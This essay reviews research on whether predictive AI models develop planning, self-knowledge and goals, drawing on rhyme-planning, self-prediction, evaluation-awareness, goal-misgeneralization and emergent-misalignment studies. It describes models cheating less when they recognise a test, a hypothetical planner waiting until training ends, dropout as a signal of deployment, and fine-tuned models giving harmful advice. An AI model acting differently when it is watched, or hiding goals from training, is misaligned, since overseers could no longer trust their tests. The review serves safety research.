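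LawZero is still building the system. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Neither source reports experimental results.

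How LawZero builds those products will affect whether the theorem applies to them. Bengio and colleagues specify a predictor that starts from random weights, not from a language model, though they think experiments with a converted language model could provide useful evidence. With a converted model, the distribution before training would consist of language models that had already learned to imitate people with goals. R_shell would then be the fraction of those models that are dangerous, and the argument that a random network is unlikely to contain a coordinated plan would not apply to them.

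## Whether accurate prediction builds planning inside the model

The theorem from Bengio and colleagues is reassuring only if gradient descent doesn't readily produce dangerous planners. Some people expect it to produce planners of some kind, because they think predicting a varied world well requires planning.

### Why a good predictor might plan

One version of this view is the argument, raised earlier against the theorem, that the best predictor of the data is likely to be a consequentialist. It runs roughly as follows:

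1. Hard and varied data reward general methods over collections of special rules.
2. A general predictor can't calculate everything, so it constantly has to choose which inputs to attend to, which calculations to do first and when to stop and answer.
3. Training shapes these choices to improve the predictions, so the predictor already selects its own internal steps for their results.
4. As the predictor becomes more capable, it learns that affecting the world could also improve its predictions.
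5. The natural way for it to generalise is to use this new option as it used the old ones.

The last step is the weakest, and the argument's author accepts that it doesn't follow logically and offers it only as a default assumption. A chess program may allocate its thinking time very well without any tendency to bribe its opponent. Cohen and Hutter's reply to Yudkowsky also applies, since whatever manages a computation needs to model only that computation.

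Paul Christiano discussed a related argument by Yudkowsky and thought it mostly right. People solve hard problems partly by deciding what to think about next, so a model that predicts their solutions may have to do something similar. If developers don't build this ability deliberately, training will probably produce it anyway, in a form they don't understand. Another participant in the discussion doubted that a predictor would have to plan as people do, since a model much simpler than a whole brain can predict most of what a person does. A third answered that such a model works better for predicting a minute of thought than two weeks of research. To predict someone's answer to a long maths problem, a model might have to break the problem into parts and solve them, perhaps in steps quite unlike the person's.

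The third participant also described a danger that could arise even if the predictor has no goal. A model might be good at planning but mediocre at working out what people are planning for. It could predict most plans correctly in training, then infer the wrong aim in an unfamiliar case and write a competent plan for achieving it. For example, when asked to continue a regulator's plan for a struggling bank, it might write one that suits a short seller. A fairly accurate predictor could make this mistake, though a very accurate one would not.

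### Would training keep a half-working planner?

A critic of the consequentialist argument objected that ordinary training ignores how predictions affect later data. The author had already assumed this, but thought a sufficiently capable system could work out how to affect the world at its first opportunity, without practice in training.

The critic then asked how gradient descent would produce such a system, since it works by improving models that partly succeed. An early planner would sometimes give up accuracy to make later predictions easier, and training would correct those errors. The author replied that an early planner would not make these errors. At first it would have no better way to serve its objective than predicting accurately. By the time it found a better way, it could also see that it should wait until training ended. The author did not know whether training's other biases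 would favour this model over a harmless one.

In response, the critic described a model that predicts well in training but crashes once people use it. That model and one that instead starts showing a picture of a paperclip would both have an equally low training loss, yet nobody expects training to produce either. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a hidden planner merely because the data allow one, but it is weaker against the original argument, because planning might help a model predict and crashing never does. Training could therefore build planning machinery because it is useful, though what that machinery would search for is an open question.

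### Two kinds of search

Looking ahead is part of predicting text accurately. Take the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", and suppose that in stored text it continues with "an accountant" 90% of the time and "a bookkeeper" 10% of the time. To forecast the very next word, a model has to consider the noun after it. If x is the text so far, y the next word and w a later word, then

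P(y | x) = Σ P(w | x) P(y | x, w),

where the sum runs over the possible later words. Here the probability of "an" is 0.9. A model that ignored the noun and gave "an" 20%, as a rough average over English, would have an expected log loss of 1.47, compared with 0.33 for the model that looked ahead. A model that does this searches over possible continuations and weighs each by how likely it is.

The consequence-aware bank model does a different kind of search. It considers its possible outputs and ranks them by what they would bring about. If s is a state of the world and U(s) is how highly the system rates it, the model picks the output y with the highest value of

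Σ P(s | the model outputs y) U(s).

Ordinary language-model training directly rewards the first kind of search. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can use what it computed at earlier words when it predicts later ones, so the loss on a later word shapes the earlier computation. If working out likely rhymes at the end of one line helps to predict the next line, gradient descent can train the network to do that. But the next word always comes from the stored text, whatever the model predicted, so training never rewards the model for choosing an output that makes later words easier to predict.

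The difference is less obvious when the model generates text. Its own words become its input, so a rhyme it worked out to predict a line now shapes the line. This can meet the behavioural definition of pursuing a goal, at least within the text, because the model may find another route to the rhyme if one is blocked. Finding a plan inside a language model is therefore not enough to tell which kind of search produced it.

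### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had trained a second network to re-express part of the model's internal activity as 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

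The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between, promoting "like", which set up the comparison. However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the features in the other poems or the model does not always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial assistant whose training went beyond prediction, so this experiment can't show that training on prediction alone produced the planning.

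Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, including both base models and versions further trained to follow instructions. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's internal activity over 85 first lines ending in that sound. To steer the model from one rhyme sound to another, they added the difference between the two averages to its activity at a single word as it processed a new line. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. Steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

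In nearly every model, steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme about as often as the model rhymed at all. This alone is weak evidence of planning, because a model that attended to "wing" only when producing the rhyme would also switch rhymes if its representation of that word were altered. A more informative test removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model recovered the intended rhyme from the remaining words more often than expected by chance. This included the base models, though the effect was usually weaker in them than in their instruction-tuned versions, so training for prediction seems to be enough to produce some writing towards a rhyme.

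In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished information a model contains from information it uses. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. This worked in the largest model of each of three families, but in ordinary text, probes looking eight words or word fragments ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at one position with activity from a prompt that ended in a different sound, and counted how often the second line took on the other rhyme. The table gives the results for replacing activity in all layers of the network, with 100 completions per figure.

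| Model | Switched rhyme, activity replaced at last word | Switched rhyme, activity replaced at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the larger Gemma model used the information the probes had found at the line break. The others kept relying on the rhyming word itself. Qwen3 32B has no public base version, so at least that model had training beyond prediction. But Maar and colleagues could also steer the base version of Gemma 3 27B at the line break, which suggests that the mechanism does not depend on later training.

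### How far ahead, and how general

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. By its definition, a model plans only if it represents a later word and that representation causes both the later word and earlier words that fit it. Hanna and Ameisen tested instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on sentences like the one about the accountant. The smallest two always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion weights correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. When the researchers switched off the features for "accountant", the model became less likely to write "an". When they made the features five times stronger in sentences that a model had got wrong, it often chose correctly. Base models from 1.7 billion weights upwards were slightly better at choosing "an" than their instruction-tuned versions, as one would expect if models learn to look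 ahead by predicting text.

They found much less planning in couplets. The Qwen models typically began the second line with little preparation, then looked back for the rhyme near the end of that line. Steering could change the rhyme in the larger models, but the new words leading up to it did not help the model reach it. This test may miss weak planning, because the researchers kept steering towards the new rhyme while comparing the two contexts, which could hide a small contribution from the words. Their result is compatible with that of Maar and colleagues if the models prepare for a rhyme only slightly, and only in the last few words.

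Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn and that pre-training puts only modest pressure on a model to learn it. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. A model in reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. The rewards could then favour searching for outputs that have particular effects, as well as better prediction.

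Code gives similar evidence. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, examined a model with 2 billion weights, Gemma 2 2B, on short programming tasks. In one task, the instruction-tuned version had to calculate the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, for which the formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Before it wrote the opening bracket, features for the later "2" were already active, and suppressing them led it to write a different program that failed. The researchers identified planning in 13 of the 60 tasks they examined and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. (The instruction-tuned model solved all of them by design, since the researchers had selected tasks it could do.)

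The base model often failed because it planned badly. On the pyramid task, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign features, it wrote the right formula. They concluded that instruction tuning improves planning that the base model already does. But on the couplet about the carrot, even the instruction-tuned version improvised. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" affected its output only at the last word.

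These results give limited support to the first half of the consequentialist argument. Training on prediction produces some look-ahead, and larger models have more of it, but the look-ahead seems to consist of separate routines. Maar and colleagues found that the parts of Gemma 2 9B that carry rhymes forward contribute little when it answers questions, and Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for rhyming. This is some evidence against the single planning component that porby described as the most likely route to a hidden goal. But it comes from models far less capable than today's best, and a model with more tasks to learn might benefit more from using the same mechanisms for several of them.

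### Planning in games

Networks that play games look further ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without the search program that normally runs alongside it. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with activity on the squares of future moves also had unusually large effects on the network's choice, so the network was using this information.

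Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the chess network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, although its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and attributes these failures to learned habits that override look-ahead.

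Leela is not a pure predictor, because its training rewards moves for their effects on the board. It learns from games against itself, in which a search program explores moves and replies and favours those that lead to wins. The network then learns to predict the moves the search favoured. Each update fits a record, as in ordinary prediction, but the network's own play helps create the next records. Within the game, Leela's look-ahead searches over possible outputs for their effects.

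The same look-ahead might also help a model trained only to predict. A network trained only on stored games between strong players would have to predict moves that the players chose by looking ahead, which is Christiano's point about predicting planners. Finding look-ahead in such a network would not show that it had the goal of making either side win.

Nainani and colleagues also describe work by Bush and colleagues on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network's internal activity encodes the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. It learned by reinforcement, from rewards for the results of its moves, and nobody gave it a model of the game. This is clear evidence that training can build planning into a network without anyone designing it. But because the network was rewarded for changing the puzzle, the result is not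 evidence that prediction alone would build a search for effects.

### What a search for effects would look like

The language-model experiments all found look-ahead within a text. They varied rhymes, nouns and programs, and measured what the model wrote next. None varied the effects that the model's output would have in the world, so they could not have detected a search for output that would produce particular effects.

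Researchers could use the same tools to look for planning in the bank example. If the model were planning, then before it printed its forecast it would have features representing how depositors would react to each possible forecast. Suppressing these features would change the forecast. The forecast would also change if the researchers told the model that depositors now withdraw their money at a different threshold, as in the earlier test for goal-directed behaviour.

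If the model was trained on human text, the researchers would also have to rule out that it was only predicting a writer who plans. A short seller who writes to depositors thinks about how they will react, so a model that predicts the letter accurately may represent those reactions too. Suppressing the features would then change the letter, just as suppressing "rabbit" changed the poem. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers could make the bank's chairman the author instead. If the model is only predicting planners, the letter's aim should change with the author. A model that searches for effects itself would push towards the same kind of outcome in both letters, even where the author would probably have written something else.

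## Whether a predictor knows about itself and its situation

To cause the bank run on purpose, a model must represent that the forecast people will read is the number it is about to output. Planning ability doesn't supply this knowledge. Records of a rival newspaper's forecasts can teach the model how depositors react. But without the link to its own output, it could predict those reactions perfectly and still output 5% rather than choose 99% for its effects, because it would treat the forecast people will read as a separate event.

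### The debate over self-models

Maxwell's "dualist" predictor, which treats data about itself like any other data, would lack this link. He pointed out that training data are rarely about the model in training, and that a model doesn't automatically understand its own code, just as people don't understand brains just by having one. Maxwell compared prediction with compression, since both depend on finding regularities. A zip program treats its own source code like any other file. If a predictor had a head start in understanding itself, he argued, the zip program should be able to shrink that code to very few bytes, because it "already knows about itself".

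Hubinger answered that training favours a short description of the model, not of the dataset. Programmers write a zip program's method by hand, but a network like GPT-2 stores nearly everything about how to make predictions in its trained weights. If the data contain so much information about the predictor that the model has to represent it, the weights hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in the part of the world model that describes this machinery. Hubinger expected a simple model to use the same machinery for both purposes. This removes the duplicate and produces what Maxwell had called an "ego", a model that identifies itself with its own description of itself.

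Maxwell agreed that a model might find its own outputs unusually easy to predict, but not that it would recognise them as its own. Someone can assume that all staplers work alike, which saves learning about each one, without concluding that they are all the same stapler. To reach that conclusion, a person must first notice each stapler as an object, and a model might never notice its own prediction machinery. Maxwell added that a network would do badly at predicting some of its own weights from the others. Hubinger replied that a model doesn't have to understand its weights, only its process of prediction and therefore its output.

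Hubinger's argument is stronger the more information the data contain about the predictor. A note that the newspaper's forecaster is usually right takes up very little space, so merging it with the prediction machinery would save almost nothing. But if the data included thousands of the forecaster's past answers, the most compact way to predict them might be to run the same machinery. Even then, the model would only have a good way to predict what the forecaster will say. It would still need to learn that its present output is the forecaster's next statement, and that a different output would change what depositors read.

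### Self-confirming predictions without a self-model

Demski pointed out that predictions can become self-confirming even if the predictor has no representation of itself. For example, someone might often ask a predictor what they will do and tend to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and its next answers make the behaviour more regular still. This feedback leads to a fixed point, even though neither the person nor the predictor is aiming for one. Demski added that a predictor able to anticipate this process might predict the fixed point from the start.

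Kosoy gave a small mathematical model of the same effect. A predictor answers A or B at random, according to how often it expects each to happen. If it answers A, then A happens 99% of the time, and if it answers B, then B always happens. The predictor assumes that its answers have no influence. When it answers B a fraction f of the time, B actually happens with frequency

f + 0.01(1 − f),

which is always slightly more than f. At 50%, for example, B happens 50.5% of the time. The predictor keeps raising its estimate until it always answers B.

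Both examples need a predictor that goes on learning, but a frozen model can drift in a similar way if its input includes the last published forecast. Take the smooth bank-run curve, which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose a frozen model has learned how depositors react to published forecasts, and each morning it publishes the chance of a run implied by yesterday's forecast. It uses that forecast in the same way whether the forecast was its own or a rival's. If the first forecast is 65%, the model publishes 66% the next day and 67% the day after, and reaches 89% by the sixteenth day. If the first forecast is 55%, later forecasts fall towards 10%.

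A rough description of the predictor can also be enough. Maxwell had noted that a machine trying to simulate its own next prediction would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end, so it might rely on a rough description of itself from the outside. To show how that could go wrong, a commenter called Bunthut imagined a predictor that believes a certain metal box makes whichever self-confirming prediction leads to the most paperclips. The box's owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. A low figure would make the owner neglect the files and buy more paper and paperclips. The predictor therefore infers that the box will give the lowest figure that would come true. Because that figure would be correct, the predictor gives it as its own answer, without ever identifying itself as the box.

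The predictor in this example does not aim for paperclips, but it needs evidence that the box does. If it believed only that the box was accurate, it would expect a self-confirming answer, but not any particular one. A model can therefore print 99% and cause a run without knowing that the forecast is its own. To print 99% because that forecast scores better than 5%, it must either know that the forecast is its own or believe that some forecaster chooses forecasts by how well they will score.

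### How well assistants predict themselves

Most experiments on self-knowledge use assistants, whose developers teach them what they are. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes that a base model may answer a question with more questions, as if continuing a list. Later training builds the character that replies, without anyone checking the model's internal states. An assistant that calls itself a language model may therefore only be repeating what it learned, so researchers look for self-knowledge that training did not supply directly.

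In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second letter of its answer to a prompt would be. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time.

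Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by working out its answer internally and then reading off the second letter. That would be an example of the shared machinery Hubinger had in mind. However, before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. They also failed on questions about longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?"

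Later results conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection that a model predicts itself better only because models are better at predicting similar models, and each is most similar to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two smaller assistants on a different prediction task and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations of its answers helped outside models predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the models writing those explanations were stronger.

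A broader test suggests that models mostly draw on general knowledge about AI. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, on behaviors such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked the models to predict the results and scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means they tracked the differences between situations perfectly.

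| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
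| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

In tests of whether an agent follows a company's policies, most of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, so the models differed in ways they could have known about. Yet frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were no better than smaller models at identifying their own tendencies. Asking a model about "you" instead of about AI agents in general mainly made its answers more flattering.

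Models do better at describing some habits that fine-tuning has just given them. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that a model could describe such a habit even though no training example named it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of change that low-rank fine-tuning can make to a matrix of weights. They reproduced most of the effect by adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, and different habits had separate patterns. For each habit, this looks more like one feature that affects both what the model does and how it describes itself than like a general self-model. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports a similar finding by Vaugrante and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned to behave harmfully rated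 themselves as more harmful, and their ratings changed again after corrective training.

### Tests, training and real use

A model could also behave differently after deployment if it recognised its situation, even if it knew little about its own habits. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models whether conversations came from tests or real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rank a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, and people scored 0.819. On prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622. One model fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it had mostly been recognising what benchmark questions look like.

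The newest commercial assistants show stronger signs of recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's safety-audit transcripts, an automated judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and linked them to a specific choice it made. The figures for three other recent models were 32% to 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about how the choices changed. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour.

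*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which models were given a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cut its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference, while telling it what the test measured did. The two results may be compatible, since peralice's added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

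These assistants have had reinforcement learning, often with automated graders, so working out how a grader scores answers could have earned them reward. A predictor trained on stored data has no such reason to look for a grader. But it might detect training through dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training but not during use. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models two sentences, applied dropout or random noise to the models' internal activity for one of them, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. Every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

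Two of the models could also tell dropout from noise to some extent without any examples, and did better as the disturbance grew stronger. According to their technical manuals, none of the eight models had been trained with either one. Fornasiere and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations, including that most of the models merely assign lower probabilities to disturbed sentences. Still, a model could notice a disturbance without understanding its own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examined related experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. It found that four open models often reported an insertion when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards the concept. The models seemed to detect something unusual without being able to identify its cause.

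The absence of dropout could signal to the frozen bank model that training is over, even when the balance sheet looks exactly like the old ones. If developers used dropout throughout training, they never calculated a gradient with it switched off, so the model's behaviour without dropout depends on how it generalises. However, they would normally also switch dropout off when checking the model on set-aside records, so its absence would not distinguish that check from deployment. Developers can also remove this signal by training without dropout, as many now do.

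### What base models show

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Several researchers have compared the base model with the later versions.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for a difference in models' internal activity between "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then tested whether the same difference separated real conversations from benchmark questions. It did to some extent in the base models, and more clearly after the first stage of assistant training. But it did so only in some layers of the network, and benchmark questions differ from conversations in many ways besides their purpose. The base models almost never mentioned being tested. At most 0.9% of their outputs contained even a weak sign of it, compared with 6.1% for the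 larger model's final version.

In the dropout experiments, the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B picked out the disturbed sentence more often than chance, so pre-training gives a model some access to the state of its own network. Every later version picked out the sentence more than 95% of the time. When Fornasiere and colleagues showed the base model a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it, its answers were no better than chance. This failure is harder to interpret, because base models are often poor at answering direct questions of any kind.

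The most relevant test for the bank example is whether a model treats its own words differently from other text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how confidently models predict the next word after reading text that they or other models had written. Assistants were more confident after their own text, and the difference grew with model size. In Olmo 3 32B, the base model showed essentially no difference. The difference appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict example assistant answers, but only for text in the assistant's part of a conversation. Later training extended it to text outside that part.

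Asvin G. and Lindsey explain that pre-training doesn't reward a model for recognising its own output, which fits Maxwell's view. But supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to predict stored text, so their result doesn't show that only reinforcement learning can produce self-recognition. Self-recognition may come mainly from training on one character far more than any other. If so, a predictor trained mostly on one author's work might develop something similar, and training on many authors would make this less likely. A base model might also recognise its own text without this affecting its confidence, which the experiment would miss.

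### Whether text about AI supplies the missing link

Maxwell's observation that training data are rarely about the model has become less true since 2019. The web now contains many explanations of how language models work, how developers test them and how they behave in use. A recent base model can learn from these that newspapers might publish a model's forecasts and that readers would react. Earlier models also wrote much of the web's text. To predict that text accurately, a new model has to represent the earlier models' habits, and the more those models resemble it, the more capacity it could save by reusing its own machinery. This makes Hubinger's condition easier to satisfy than when he proposed it.

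Such text still describes AI systems from the outside. Pages collected before a model's release contain a great deal about its predecessors and very little about the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar's results are consistent with this, because even assistants that know they are AI seem to predict their own behaviour mainly from a theory of AI assistants in general. No experiment described here tested whether a base model connects that theory with the output it is producing.

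A prompt could supply the connection by stating that a language model is writing the next number and that the newspaper will print it. A base model would treat this statement as part of a document and predict what comes next. If documents of that kind usually show an AI forecaster weighing the effects of its answer, the continuation may show the same. The self-knowledge would then belong to the character, which fits the simulator view. However, text about AI can also change how a model behaves more generally.

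LawZero's predictor would learn about its own position by design, because LawZero's guardrail would use the predictor to estimate the effects of releasing each answer. Maxwell's dualism would be valuable here because it would let the predictor estimate the effects of releasing "the system's answer" without treating that answer as the one it is now choosing. Whether the predictor keeps the two apart would depend on its training, and Hubinger's argument is stronger for a predictor that has to model itself in detail.

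## Behaviour that no training example rewarded

The case against the bank run assumes that models rarely pursue a goal unless training selected for it. But the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in training, so training never tested much of what the model does. Since 2021, researchers have deliberately changed what models encounter after training. Some models then behaved in ways that no training example had called for, and the researchers could usually explain afterwards how training had led to the behaviour.

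### A coin in a new place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the coin experiment mentioned earlier, which used a video game called CoinRun. The agents learned by reinforcement, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. When the researchers made the end wall passable, an agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was heading right rather than towards the wall.

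An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward led to this behaviour because, on every training level, running right earned exactly as much as seeking the coin would have, and it was apparently easier to learn. Moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed the problem, and a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) got the same improvement by varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level.

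A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that reward only partly explains an agent's behaviour. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's design and the training algorithm.

The agents were goal-directed in the behavioural sense, since they reached the end of many levels by different routes. But the researchers say their work does not demonstrate inner optimisation. An agent could run right competently without searching through plans.

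### Narrow training, wider changes

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding that Betley and others had published the year before. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a commercial assistant, on examples that answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although the fine-tuning examples contained nothing of the kind. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

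*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded it for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example, so the researchers concluded that the wider change must be easy for training to find, perhaps because the model already contained a representation of it.

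They looked for that representation among 2.1 million features of GPT-4o's internal activity, extracted using its pre-training text. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active after every kind of bad fine-tuning they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Pre-training gave the model a representation of unpleasant characters because that representation helped to predict what such people write. Fine-tuning then made the model rely on it more, since this one change improved the fit to all the bad examples at once. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how little evidence this could take. If the model starts with a 0.1% probability that the assistant in the conversation is malicious, and a malicious assistant is 18 times as likely as a well-meaning one to write a given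 piece of insecure code, then three examples raise the probability to 85% by Bayes' rule. A malicious assistant will also behave differently on other subjects. Fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian updating, but both favour an explanation that covers many examples at once.

If this account is right, changing what the bad behaviour implies about the assistant should change how far it spreads. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a test of this on models that had learned to cheat at tasks. Training on documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad character removed the emergent misalignment. Characters can also influence an assistant without any examples of assistant behaviour. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 stories about human characters, and in ordinary chat the assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled.

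### How robust the effect is

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the fine-tuning early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. The apparently rapid reversal of misalignment also largely disappeared once they controlled for response length, which casts some doubt on Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 harmless examples were enough to undo misalignment.

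In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Rates measured in the usual way also depend on which questions researchers ask and which model judges the answers.

Fine-tuning may cause some of the change by undoing earlier assistant training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. Even the highest-voted answers caused some misalignment, though the most down-voted ones caused more. Each fine-tuned model also tended to answer badly the same questions as its base model, though the correlation was modest, averaging about 0.3 on the larger question sets. This suggests that fine-tuning partly exposed behaviour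 left over from pre-training. The loss of assistant training can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment in models that had never had safety training.

When the behaviour does spread, its rate on the trained subject roughly predicts its rate elsewhere. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how often models showed a trained behaviour inside and outside the subject of their fine-tuning. When they converted both rates to the scale of a normal distribution, the results for Qwen and Llama models fell roughly on the same straight line. If, for illustration, the line put the outside rate 1.5 standard deviations below the inside rate, a model that misbehaved 50% of the time on the trained subject would misbehave 7% of the time elsewhere, and one at 90% would misbehave 41% of the time elsewhere. Changing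 the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, while changing which layers were trained could alter its slope. We would expect this regularity if the outside behaviour comes from what the model learned on the trained subject.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao and Wu (2026) propose that a model has a default persona, which influences it in every context, and more local personas, to explain why only some behaviour spreads beyond the training context. On their account, fine-tuning that alters the default persona changes behaviour widely, while fine-tuning that alters a local persona changes it only in contexts close to the training one.

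### Cues that bring out the behaviour

A model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when something in its input resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. They then asked the model questions unrelated to recipes, in both an ordinary and a sea-themed version.

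| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

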